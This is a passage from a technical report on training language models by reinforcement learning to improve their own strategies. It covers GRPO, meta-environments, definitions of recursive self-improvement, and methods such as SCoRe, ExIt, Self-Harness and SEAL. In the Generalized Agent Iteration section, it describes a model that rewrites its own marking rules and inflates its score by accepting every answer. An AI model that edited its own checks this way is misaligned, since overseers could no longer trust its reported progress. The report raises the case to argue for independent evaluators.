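# Training language models by reinforcement learning to improve their own reasoning strategies

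## What it means to train a model to improve its own way of solving problems

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and making the ones that scored well more likely next time. Developers now use it heavily on language models. They usually give the model a mathematics or programming problem, have it write out some reasoning and an answer, and reward it if the answer is right. A newer line of work uses the same method to reward the model for improving how it solves problems. The model reviews a batch of solved and failed problems and writes a change to the way it will approach later ones, such as a better set of instructions. The reward is based on how much better it does on those later problems.

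Suppose a model is given ten algebra problems, each with the instruction "Solve the equation and give the answer." It gets most of them wrong and repeats the same mistakes: it divides both sides by x, which loses the solution x = 0, and it never checks an answer against the original equation. Someone then rewrites the instruction: "Move everything to one side and factor. Never divide by an expression that contains x. Substitute each answer back in before you give it." On ten new problems, the model gets 3 right with the old instruction and 6 with the new one, though the model itself has not changed. In the kind of training this report covers, the model rewrites the instruction itself, and its reward is the increase in correct answers, here from 3 to 6.

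### Weights, context and policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. For a language model, the situation is a problem x and the action is an answer y. The policy is usually written π(y | x, c), the probability that the model writes y when given problem x after context c. The context is the text that comes before the problem. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes in it system prompts, instructions, libraries of written skills and any other text that shapes behaviour. The notation leaves out the model's weights, often written θ, which are the billions of numbers that training sets. The weights and the context together determine the policy.

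Changing either the weights or the context can therefore change the policy. In the algebra example, only the context changed, and the score on fresh problems doubled. This is a change of policy in the full sense, but it disappears as soon as someone deletes the added text.

Not everything in the context deserves the name of strategy. A note reading "the answer to problem 4 is 7" would sit in c, would raise the score on the old ten problems, and would be worthless on any others. The strategy is the reusable part of the policy, the part that applies to many problems: instructions, procedures, or code that the model calls as a tool. (Plenty of strategy lives in the weights too. The model in the example evidently knew how to factor. The new instruction got it to do so at the right moment.)

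### Ordinary training: a verifier and a group of samples

Training needs a verifier, which is a program or another model that decides whether an answer is correct. For algebra, a few lines of code are enough. They compare the solutions at the end of the model's text with an answer key and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of how elegant the reasoning is.

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself. It is expected on an easy problem, but on a hard one it marks an unusual success that training should reinforce more strongly. Older methods train a second network, a value model, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced with the DeepSeekMath model, does not use a value model, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. Instead, GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares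 each attempt's reward with the group's average.

Suppose the model attempts one equation eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. (The standard formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.) The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every piece of text in the two right attempts slightly more probable and every piece in the six wrong ones slightly less probable, with a cap on how far one update can go. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

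### Two kinds of environment

In reinforcement learning, an environment presents the model with a situation, takes its action and returns a reward. Ordinary training uses a single-task environment, where each episode contains one problem. Training a model to improve its strategy requires a meta-environment, where the action is an edit to the strategy. In this environment, a solver answers problems under the current instruction, and an improver reads the solver's record and writes a new instruction. The same model can play both roles.

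| | Single-task environment | Meta-environment |
|---|---|---|
| State | One algebra problem, under an instruction that never changes | The current instruction, plus the record of ten attempts under it |
| Action | An answer | An edit: the rewritten instruction |
| Transition | The episode ends with the answer | The solver works under the new instruction, which produces a new record |
| Reward | 1 if the verifier accepts the answer, otherwise 0 | Score after the edit minus score before it: 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
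| What persists after the episode | Nothing in the context; the training algorithm may adjust the weights | The rewritten instruction, ready for the next round |

Chen and colleagues train an improver on this before-and-after difference. Their record contains the problems, the solver's outputs, the correct answers and a mark for each. This detail matters because an improver given only a score, such as "3 out of 10", would have to guess at the cause.

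The ten new problems matter as well. They form a held-out set, meaning that the improver never sees them. If the score came from the original ten, the best possible edit would be a list of their answers. (Ten keeps the arithmetic readable but is far too few for real use. If both instructions had the same true success rate of 45%, the new one would still come out three or more ahead about one time in eight.)

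For a single round, the meta-environment is a single-task environment. The problem is "Write a better instruction", the answer is the new instruction, and the verifier runs a solver with both the old and new instructions and subtracts the old score from the new one. GRPO works here without modification. It samples eight rewrites, scores each, and compares each score with the group average. The main practical difference is the compute needed for scoring. Checking one algebra answer takes a comparison of two strings, while scoring eight rewrites on ten problems takes eighty runs of the solver, plus ten more for the old instruction.

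Unlike an answer to an algebra problem, which does not change the next problem, a rewritten instruction affects the next round. It becomes part of the solver's policy, so it shapes the next record the improver reads. A bad rule written in round one is still there in round two, where the improver has to identify and remove it.

### Who makes the change

Ordinary training also improves the policy. With enough GRPO on algebra, the same model might well score 6 out of 10 under the old instruction, so the scores alone would not distinguish the two kinds of training. They differ in the mechanism that turns experience into changes in how the model solves problems.

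Under GRPO, the model produces answers, and an optimiser uses their scores to calculate how to change each weight. The optimiser is a formula that people wrote, and it runs outside the model. When the model instead writes a new instruction, the training code just copies the text into the context, so the model's output is itself the change.

This shifts a good deal of work onto the model. An optimiser has built-in methods for deciding which actions deserve credit, estimating which changes will improve results, and balancing known successes against new attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that an improver has to do the equivalent by reasoning in words. It has to judge whether the factoring rule helped or the batch was just easier, whether a second rule about checking answers would fix the remaining failures or make the solver run out of room, and whether to refine an instruction or discard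 it. A model can be excellent at algebra and poor at these judgements, which is the main argument for training on them directly.

When people train an improver, an outside optimiser such as GRPO still adjusts its weights, but now according to the improvement reward. The model edits the instruction within each episode, and the optimiser updates the weights between episodes so that the model learns how to edit. After training stops, a model that learned to edit can keep changing its policy without the optimiser, unlike a model that learned only to answer, whose policy stays fixed.

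The boundary is not always this clear. For example, a model can write its own practice problems, and a standard optimiser can then train the model on them. It is fair to call this a mixture, because the model chooses the training material but the optimiser makes the change.

### The answer, the strategy and the procedure

"The model improved itself" can mean that it improved an answer, a strategy, or the procedure that edits the strategy. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinctions and treats the three as separate scopes of comparison. Confusing them is probably the most common way to overrate a result.

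A solver improves an answer when it rereads its work on problem 4, sees that it lost a root, and corrects it. Self-Refine, a well-known early method, has one model draft, criticise and revise in this way. The revision may help, but it can also backfire, since models sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. In either case, the solver starts problem 5 with the same policy as before. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from lasting improvement by what changes, regardless of whether the criticism came from the model or an outside tool. Saving the corrected answer to disk does not count as lasting improvement unless something reusable changes with it.

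The rewritten instruction, with its 3 and its 6, is an example of improving the strategy. So are changes to the model's weights and to the rest of the harness, which is the code around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and checks.

The improver also follows an instruction, perhaps "Read the failures and add one rule for each." Following this faithfully produces a long list of petty rules. Suppose the model changes the instruction to "Group the failures by cause, then write one rule for the most common cause." The solver's score on algebra problems stays the same at first, because its own instruction hasn't changed. Any benefit shows up later, in the quality of the instructions the revised improver writes for the solver, so measuring improvements to the improver's procedure is slow and takes a lot of compute.

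### When a loop is recursive

The algebra loop is not recursive merely because it repeats. Over fifty rounds, the score may climb from 3 to 6 to 8. But if the improver's weights and its own instruction stay the same throughout, it produces the fiftieth edit by the same procedure as the first, and only the input has changed. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

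A usable test, from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a retained modification changes how the system produces the next improvement. The system has to keep the change, so a trick that the improver uses once and forgets doesn't qualify. The change also has to affect the procedure for producing improvements, so a better algebra instruction fails the test however much it raises the score.

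Systems differ in whether the agent can change the process that improves it. In Agent Plasticity, an experiment on chess, Go, Hex and the computer game NetHack, agents pass on tools, skills and notes over 20 or 40 rounds under a fixed improvement protocol. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the revised agents write the later edits, so changing the agent also changes what produces those edits, although the rule for choosing which past version to build on stayed fixed. *Gödel Agent*, which rewrites its own running logic, can also change its own improvement process.

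The test works less well when one model plays both roles and the roles share a context. The line "Substitute each answer back in" would then be part of the improver's input as well as the solver's. The loop strictly passes, because a retained edit has altered the procedure. That result is unimpressive, since the line almost certainly does not improve later edits.

A system can pass this test without gaining from it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* uses two terms from Duan and colleagues to make this distinction. Recursion is structural when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and effective when it also produces better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, includes the same distinction in a scale of evidence that runs from adaptation within one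 task, through lasting gains in capability and inherited revisions of the process, to verified gains in the improver.

SICA shows how wide the gap between structural and effective recursion can be. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that SICA's success rate on 50 real software-repair tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 self-edits, at a cost of about $7,000. But the experiment had no comparison run with a fixed updater, so it does not show how much of the gain came from recursion and how much 15 rounds of plain editing would have achieved anyway.

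It seems wiser to define recursion and compounding gains separately. A loop is recursive if a kept edit changes the procedure that makes later edits. Its gains compound if the improved system makes further improvements that are larger or take fewer resources than those made by the system before it, which only measurement can establish. Some definitions include success as part of recursion. The Alignment Forum's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* goes furthest, claiming that once a system can improve its ability to improve, each step yields "exponentially more improvements" than the last. But an edit can make the procedure worse, or improve it by a shrinking amount, so that successive rounds of a fully recursive loop add 3 right answers, then 2, then 1. Wu and colleagues read the evidence as showing that some systems have improved the way they produce updates, in limited settings, but that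 none has shown reliable acceleration.

AI companies also use "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do AI research and build better versions of themselves. Scribner explains this sense in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026). It is broader than training a model to improve its own way of solving problems.

### Generalized Agent Iteration

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes generalized policy iteration, a standard pattern in reinforcement learning, as two processes that drive each other. Evaluation estimates how much reward the current policy will earn from each situation. Improvement shifts the policy towards the actions that look best by those estimates. This makes the estimates out of date, so evaluation runs again. In the textbook case, people write both processes, and training changes the policy but not the processes themselves.

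Generalized Agent Iteration, a September 2026 framework whose name echoes that pattern, rests on two questions: whether the mechanism that makes the improvements is part of the agent, and whether the standard of success lies outside the agent.

The questions are independent, and the algebra example can illustrate every combination. In GRPO with an answer key, the improving mechanism and the standard are both outside the agent. Self-rewarding methods replace the answer key with the model's own opinion of its answers, which moves the standard inside but leaves the optimiser outside. If a model rewrites its own instruction and is tested on a held-out set with a fixed key, the mechanism is inside and the standard is outside. If the model rewrites both the instruction and the marking rules, both are inside. It can then raise its score from 3 to 10 in a single edit by accepting every answer, and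 nothing in the loop distinguishes this from progress.

The first question matters for recursion because a system's edits can only change parts of that system. If a separate, frozen model writes all the edits, the solver may keep improving, but the procedure for improving it will not. Even when a model writes its own edits, as in the algebra example, the loop becomes recursive only when those edits can also change how the model writes later ones.

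*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) sets out a system for which both answers are yes, with definitions that it takes over from Zhou and colleagues. Each generation k consists of a model Θ, a harness H, an improvement procedure Φ and a store D of experience and feedback. The step to the next generation is

(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Φ appears twice on the right-hand side, once as the function being applied and once as one of its own inputs. Without the Φ inside the brackets and the one on the left-hand side, the equation describes the fifty-round algebra loop, in which the improver is fixed. The evaluator is a separate set of tasks with a scoring criterion that Φ cannot read, train on or modify. It scores only the model and harness, so it measures the improvement procedure indirectly, through the systems that procedure produces.

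Some would raise the standard during training. A blog post titled *Recursive Self-Improvement* treats "raise the bar itself" as the defining feature of recursive self-improvement, so that later rounds face something harder. Harder problems are needed because once the solver gets ten out of ten, it can learn nothing more from the old ones. This conflicts with a fixed standard less than it may seem, provided that difficulty and correctness stay separate. A model may propose harder equations for itself without gaining any control over what counts as a solution. Absolute Zero, a training method in which one model both sets and solves its tasks, works this way, and its only source of reward is a program that executes code.

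The "cannot train on" requirement is the demanding part of the evaluator's definition, and the algebra example does not yet meet it. The improver is never shown the ten new problems, but its reward is the score on them, so over many episodes the optimiser will favour whatever kind of edit happens to suit those ten. Judging the trained improver reliably requires another set of problems that has never supplied a reward.

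## What training on single answers already teaches, and where it stops

Training a model to edit its own strategy takes a lot of compute. Two other kinds of training take less and need only single answers and a verifier. One teaches the model to revise an answer it has already given. The other is ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which can change the model's strategies as a side effect. A developer who gets good enough results from these methods doesn't need a meta-environment.

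### Teaching a model to correct itself

Asking a model to recheck its work can lower its accuracy if it hasn't been trained to do so. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from the MATH test set, then told it there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model turned a wrong answer into a right one on 4.6% of the problems and did the reverse on 15.8%.

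*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISE, an early attempt to train this weakness away. RISE turns one problem into several turns. At each turn the model sees the problem, its earlier attempts and a fixed instruction to correct its answer, and a correct new attempt earns a reward of 1. To make training data, the current model produces its own attempts, mistakes included. Then either a stronger model writes a better response to follow each attempt, or the model itself writes 16 candidates and an answer checker picks the best. The model learns to imitate these better responses, with more weight on those that earned more reward, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

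With a stronger model as teacher, this worked fairly well. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters got 37.3% right on its first attempt and 55.0% by majority vote over five successive attempts. Some of that gain comes from voting, so the fair comparison is with a vote over five independent first attempts, which got 51.0%. On the harder MATH problems, the two methods tied at 10.4% for Llama 2, but Mistral-7B got 18.4% with successive attempts and 9.5% with independent ones.

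Without the teacher, however, five turns did worse than a vote over five independent attempts. Llama 3 8B, trained on its own best responses, rose from 65.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K over five turns, while the vote reached 80.7%. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of this version of the training and expected more rounds to help.

Kumar and colleagues trained without a teacher and explained why imitation struggles. A model trained on a fixed collection of corrections learns to repair the mistakes in that collection, but training changes which mistakes it makes. It can also learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on new attempts the model makes during training. The first stage rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so that there are still mistakes to correct.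 The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for improvement between them. On MATH, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. The original model's second attempts were 11.2 points less accurate than its first, so most of the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points comes from eliminating that loss.

### Exploratory Iteration

SCoRe trains on two attempts. Training on longer chains of attempts in the same way requires choosing a maximum length in advance and generating every step. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) introduces Exploratory Iteration (ExIt), which avoids both requirements by turning the model's partial solutions into new training problems.

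Given the equation x² = 5x, a model might answer x = 5 and miss the root x = 0. ExIt stores the problem and this answer in a buffer. A later training episode starts with either a new problem or, half the time in the maths experiments, a stored one. For a stored problem, the prompt contains the old answer under the instruction "Improve your current response to this request", and the model makes one revision. GRPO compares eight such revisions and updates the weights. A revised answer can also go into the buffer and be revised again in a later episode, so chains of revisions grow across training even though no single episode contains more than one step.

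The buffer is small (512 entries for maths), so ExIt keeps the entries the model can learn most from, as measured by the variance of the rewards in the group of eight. If four revisions find the missing root and four do not, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for right-or-wrong rewards. If all eight get the same reward, it is zero. A newly stored answer is given the variance of the problem it came from until the model has tried it.

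For tasks with graded scores, the reward for a revision is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it closes. Raising a program's score from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.5, and lowering it earns zero. This rewards improving the answer, not improving the way the model answers. In maths, a correct answer earns 1, even if it was already correct and the revision left it unchanged.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike, which is a problem for a method that uses those outputs as input. ExIt therefore sometimes prompts the model for a significantly different approach instead of an improvement. The full version also scales each attempt's advantage by how far it is from the rest of its group.

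Jiang and colleagues tested a different small model on each of three kinds of task: competition maths, tool use (making the right sequence of software calls for a user) and machine-learning engineering (writing programs for past competitions on the website Kaggle). The table gives percentage scores on problems kept out of training after 16 revisions (four for tool use), with the change since the first answer in brackets.

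| Training | Maths | Tool use | Machine-learning engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 (−0.4) | 60.5 (+0.1) | 4.2 (+2.4) |
| Ordinary GRPO | 18.7 (+1.1) | 73.5 (−0.5) | 48.0 (+9.1) |
| GRPO with problems chosen by variance | 18.8 (+0.9) | 75.4 (+1.0) | 53.0 (+11.9) |
| The same, plus revision steps | 19.6 (+1.2) | 75.5 (+3.4) | 47.8 (+9.4) |
| The same, plus requests for a different approach | 20.1 (+1.6) | 76.8 (+0.6) | 57.3 (+10.1) |
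| Full ExIt | 20.4 (+2.0) | 76.4 (+1.2) | 58.6 (+8.4) |

ExIt wins in every column against ordinary GRPO, but the brackets complicate the story. In machine-learning engineering it finishes 10.6 points ahead, yet gains slightly less from revising than GRPO does. Subtracting the bracketed figures puts the first answers at about 50% and 39%, so the whole advantage was there before any revision. In maths, about half of the 1.7-point advantage comes from revising. Practice at revision seems to have worked partly as extra, more varied training data. (The engineering column also rests on three test competitions, and scores for some variants differed by several points between training runs.)

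The clearest sign that the model learned a skill comes from maths. The average stored answer had been revised fewer than two times during training, yet at test time the model was still adding corrections at the sixteenth step on most test sets.

### When revision runs out

A model can improve at revising without improving its first answers. In *REVES*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that two models with identical first-answer accuracy can differ in how often they reach a correct answer by revising. Their method, which resembles ExIt, takes the wrong answers that preceded a successful correction and turns each into a separate exercise in which the model either revises the answer or judges whether it is correct. On a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 18.9% at the first attempt, compared with 18.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With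 up to 32 attempts and feedback from test cases, the figures were 29.5% and 23.0%.

The REVES model's advantage depends heavily on that feedback. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 45.7%, against 33.5% for the comparison model, when it had 32 attempts and a checker with the true answers stopped it at the first correct one. With four attempts and only the model's own confidence to decide when to stop, the scores were 19.6% and 18.7%. On MATH problems under the same conditions, REVES scored slightly lower than the comparison model. Revising an answer and deciding when to stop are separate skills, and a model needs both when the user has no answer key.

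Further revision also stops helping once the model keeps returning to the same few answers. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, call such a set of answers an attractor. Across 27 combinations of revision method, model and test set, 53.8% of runs entered one within the first four rounds. The models had no special training in revision, so the figure may be lower for a model trained with ExIt, whose requests for a different approach are aimed at this kind of repetition. Switching between two models partway through cut the rate by 21 percentage points, which suggests that attractors depend more on the model than on the problem.

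### Each problem starts from scratch

Revising an answer doesn't change the strategy that produced it, so even an algebra solver that always catches its mistake will divide by x again on the next problem. RISE and ExIt train a general habit of revising into the model's weights, but the model doesn't keep what it works out about a particular kind of problem and has to work it out again next time. ExIt's buffer does carry material from one episode to the next, but only old answers to be revised, and users of the finished model have no buffer.

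Revising each answer separately wastes more attempts when the same mistake keeps coming back. If the solver divides by x on six problems in ten and needs two revisions to recover each time, 100 problems take 120 extra attempts. One added line in the instruction could prevent most of them. If the problems have little in common, no such line exists, and revising each answer separately is sensible. Jiang and colleagues suggest applying ExIt's approach to the system prompt, so that each revision would change a strategy rather than a single answer.

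### Ordinary training changes strategies too

A good objection to training an editor is that GRPO already improves the model's strategy by updating its weights, because it reinforces the choice of method along with the rest of a successful attempt. If attempts that factor the equation succeed more often than attempts that divide by x, the model will learn to factor on this problem and on others like it.

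Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, observed this in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and renamed the numbers in each problem so that the model could not rely on arithmetic it already knew. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In inversion problems, it gets the result and must find the starting number.

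Two methods can solve either kind of problem. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation but on an inversion problem produces an equation that the model must then solve. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first, which suits inversion but is awkward for evaluation. For example, if adding 5 and then multiplying by 2 gives 8, then halving 8 gives 4 and subtracting 5 gives −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

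The researchers first trained separate copies of the model on worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. Each copy's solutions used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or one of the two at random. Then they ran GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on the harder kind of problem.

| Methods in the worked solutions | All problems, before GRPO | All problems, after | Inversion, after | Evaluation, after |
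|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 96.0 | 11.6 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 11.0 | 99.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

The model that had seen both methods initially chose between them more or less at random. Within about 40 training steps, it was using forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. When the researchers made 90% of the training problems evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match and accuracy on the mixture stayed near perfect, so the model had not simply settled on one method.

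The model also got better at carrying out each method, though more slowly. The clearest evidence is the backward-only copy, which had no choice of method to learn. Its accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. This improvement required harder training problems. When GRPO instead used problems with two to five operations, both one-method copies got slightly worse on the harder test, while the two-method copy still improved to 60.0% by getting better at choosing a method.

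So ordinary training taught the model a rule that a person might write as "Work backwards when the starting number is unknown." An improver that edits the instructions would have to do better than ordinary training to be worth using.

### Methods the model has never seen

After GRPO, the model trained only on forward reasoning still solved just 11.0% of inversion problems, because it never discovered backward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any of their experiments. GRPO can only reinforce what the model happens to try, and a small model trained for up to 20 passes on one style of solution probably tries little else. The result shows that reinforcement learning can fail to find a missing strategy even when the strategy is simple, but not that it always will.

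Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a setting where reinforcement learning produces new strategies. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, so they knew all its training data. They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a target letter, with too little space to write out every step. The model learned to combine rules into shortcuts. For example, from the rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". After this training, it could solve problems from the two hardest groups within 16 attempts, though it had previously solved none of them even with 1,024 attempts at each.

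The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, in simplifying logic circuits. It even used one shortcut that the training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

These shortcuts are new procedures built from steps the model already knew. They did not reliably appear when the initial training included the same number of reductions but fewer of them in unbroken sequences. This fits another result from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose model learned to chain three to five sub-problems only if it had already seen examples with two. Reinforcement learning seems able to combine and compress what a model can already do, but there is much less evidence that it can teach a wholly different approach.

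Tests on ordinary maths problems have not settled whether training teaches a model to find solutions it could not already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out the sceptical case that training mostly shifts probability among solutions the model can already produce, because a problem it never solves gives it no successful attempt to learn from. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. But 256 failures are weak evidence that the original model could not solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about three times in four.

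### A strategy nobody can read

A model can also stop using a strategy learned this way when the problems change. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to find inputs that make a given string function produce a given output. On problems like those in training, the model was about 90% accurate, and in 85% of cases it worked out the answer from the function's structure. On three harder sets, it did so less than half the time and otherwise kept guessing whole strings, often until it ran out of space. On functions whose output differs in length from their input, accuracy fell to 6%.

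The model had a good method but stopped using it. Pang and Wang had to classify the model's written reasoning to find the fault, then train it again to repair it. They largely restored the method by mixing in problems with exactly one solution, where training more clearly rewards working the answer out. If the method had been written in the instructions, someone could at least have read it and changed it, although a model can ignore instructions too.

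A developer's choice of method depends a lot on when they discover the need for a better strategy. If they know in advance and have practice problems and a verifier, ordinary reinforcement learning is the natural first choice. The runs in *Select and Improve* used 1,024 problems and took two to three hours on at most four graphics processors, though the model was very small. If the need appears only in use, such as when a customer's data has a quirk that no training problem contained, the developer has to collect new problems and train again. A model that can edit its own instructions could respond after one batch of failures, if it has learned to write helpful edits.

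## Choosing what the model may edit: instructions, surrounding code or weights

A developer who lets a model edit its own strategy has to choose where to keep that strategy. For example, the rule "Substitute each answer back in before you give it" could be a line in the solver's instructions, or a few lines of harness code that do the substitution and return the problem to the solver if the check fails. The developer could also fine-tune the model on worked solutions that end with the check, until it checks its answers without a reminder.

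| | Instructions | Harness code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one edit | Run the solver on some problems | The same, once the code works | Usually fine-tune a copy first, then run it on some problems |
| Persistence | Lasts while the text is in the context, where it takes up space on every problem | Lasts while the program is in use | Lasts wherever the model goes, at no extra cost per answer, but later updates can erase it |
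| Reversal | Delete the text | Restore the old file | Restore a saved copy; removing one edit from a series is hard |
| Readability | Anyone can read it | A programmer can read it | People can read the data or code behind the change, but rarely the change itself |
| Risk to other abilities | Low, and limited to prompts that contain the text | Moderate: a bug can stop the solver on every task | High: one change can affect everything the model does |

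Instructions are the sensible place to start, and the improver in *Learning to Self-Evolve* edits them. The main reasons to let the model edit the surrounding code or weights too are that a solver can fail to follow an instruction and that some strategies are hard to put into words.

### Harness edits without training

Code can take over part of a job that an instruction leaves to the model. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models edit the harness they were running in. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, tended to get stuck in long series of tool calls without producing the file a task required. One of its edits switched on a limit in the harness. After 50 tool messages, the harness now sends the model a message telling it to stop repeating the failed approach, summarise what is known and take the smallest remaining step. The model still has to follow the message, but it no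 longer has to detect that it is stuck.

Self-Harness involves no training. A fixed model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures that share an immediate cause (such as a missing file) and an underlying habit (such as exploring for too long). The same model reads these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure and confined to listed parts of the harness. Every proposal then runs on two sets of tasks: a held-in set, which supplied the failures, and a held-out set. If Δ_in and Δ_ho are the changes in the number of successful attempts on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

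Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0

An edit fails if it gains ten successes on one set but loses one on the other. When several edits pass, the system merges them and starts the next round from the result.

Starting from a deliberately minimal harness, three models all improved on three benchmarks. GLM-5 had both the largest and the smallest gain. On held-out tasks in AppWorld, where an agent works across several applications, it went from 41.1% to 77.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, it went from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra success in 66 attempts.

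The held-out scores are probably somewhat too high, because the same tasks were used to choose which edits to keep. An edit with no effect would also pass the acceptance rule by luck more than a quarter of the time, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Luck could easily explain the small gains, though not a jump like the one on AppWorld. More repeats would help, but testing one edit on the 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which require work in a computer's command line, already takes 128 attempts.

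### Training a model to edit the harness

In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the editor with reinforcement learning. They started from the results of Meta-Harness, a method in which a coding agent tries many versions of a harness and keeps the one that works best on average. A model then condensed the record of that search, including the failures, into a "playbook" of which edits had helped or hurt, and when. The editor, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, reads a single task, the code of the best harness and the playbook, and writes a patch for that task alone.

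GRPO trains the editor, while the solver's weights stay fixed. For each training task, the editor writes several patches, the solver attempts the task under each patched harness, and the solver's performance sets the patch's reward. A patch that the system cannot apply, or that fails validation, gets zero reward and never runs, so the editor learns to write working code and no compute is wasted on broken patches. The finished system is more lenient and falls back on the unpatched harness when a patch fails.

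The table compares Turbo Harness with the best single harness on three benchmarks. SWE-smith-MR consists of software-repair tasks from 25 code repositories. The costs cover only the solver, leaving out the original search, the training and the call to the editor.

| Benchmark and solver | Success, single harness | Success, Turbo Harness | Cost per task, single | Cost per task, Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
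| SWE-smith-MR, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 64.0% | $0.15 | $0.14 |
| SWE-smith-MR, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70.7% | 88.0% | $0.31 | $0.05 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 59.3% | $0.15 | $0.18 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.4% | 54.4% | $0.47 | $0.33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5% | 55.5% | $1.56 | $1.38 |

It also did better on four other benchmarks, by between 2 and 10 points.

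Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using SWE-smith-MR with Claude Haiku. An untrained editor with the playbook scored 50.0%, and a trained editor without it scored 49.3%, both slightly below the single harness at 50.7%. A trained editor with the playbook reached 64.0%. Training therefore seems to have taught the small model to pick the right known edit for a task, more than to invent new ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, scored 61.3% with the same playbook and no training. With only 50 test tasks, that 2.7-point gap is close to a tie, so a developer who can afford a strong editor may not need to train one.

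Turbo Harness discards each patch after its task, so the editor can't reuse what it worked out on one task in the next. Only the playbook and the editor's skill carry over. Self-Harness keeps its edits, but the model that writes them does not improve through training.

### SEAL: learning to write training data

Editing weights is harder, because a model cannot usefully write out billions of numbers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model instead writes the material for its own fine-tuning. This material, called a "self-edit", can contain training text, settings such as the learning rate, or both.

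SEAL has two nested loops. The inner loop tests one self-edit:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads some context C, such as an encyclopedia passage, and writes a self-edit SE.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning on SE turns a copy of the model into a new model with weights θ′.
3. The new model takes a test τ, such as questions about the passage with the passage removed.
4. The self-edit gets a reward r based on the result.

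The outer loop repeats this for many contexts and self-edits, then updates the original model's weights θ so that the model writes more self-edits like the successful ones. During training, each copy with weights θ′ is temporary and used only to produce a score.

The basic reward r is 1 if fine-tuning on the self-edit improved the model's performance on τ and 0 otherwise, so a gain of one point counts as much as a gain of thirty. In the experiments with passages, Zweiger and colleagues rewarded only the best of five self-edits for each passage.

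The outer loop tries to maximise the expected reward, but the reward depends on θ in two ways. The weights determine which self-edit the model writes, and they are also the starting point for the fine-tuning. If the reward changed smoothly with the weights, the gradient (the direction in which to adjust them) would have two terms:

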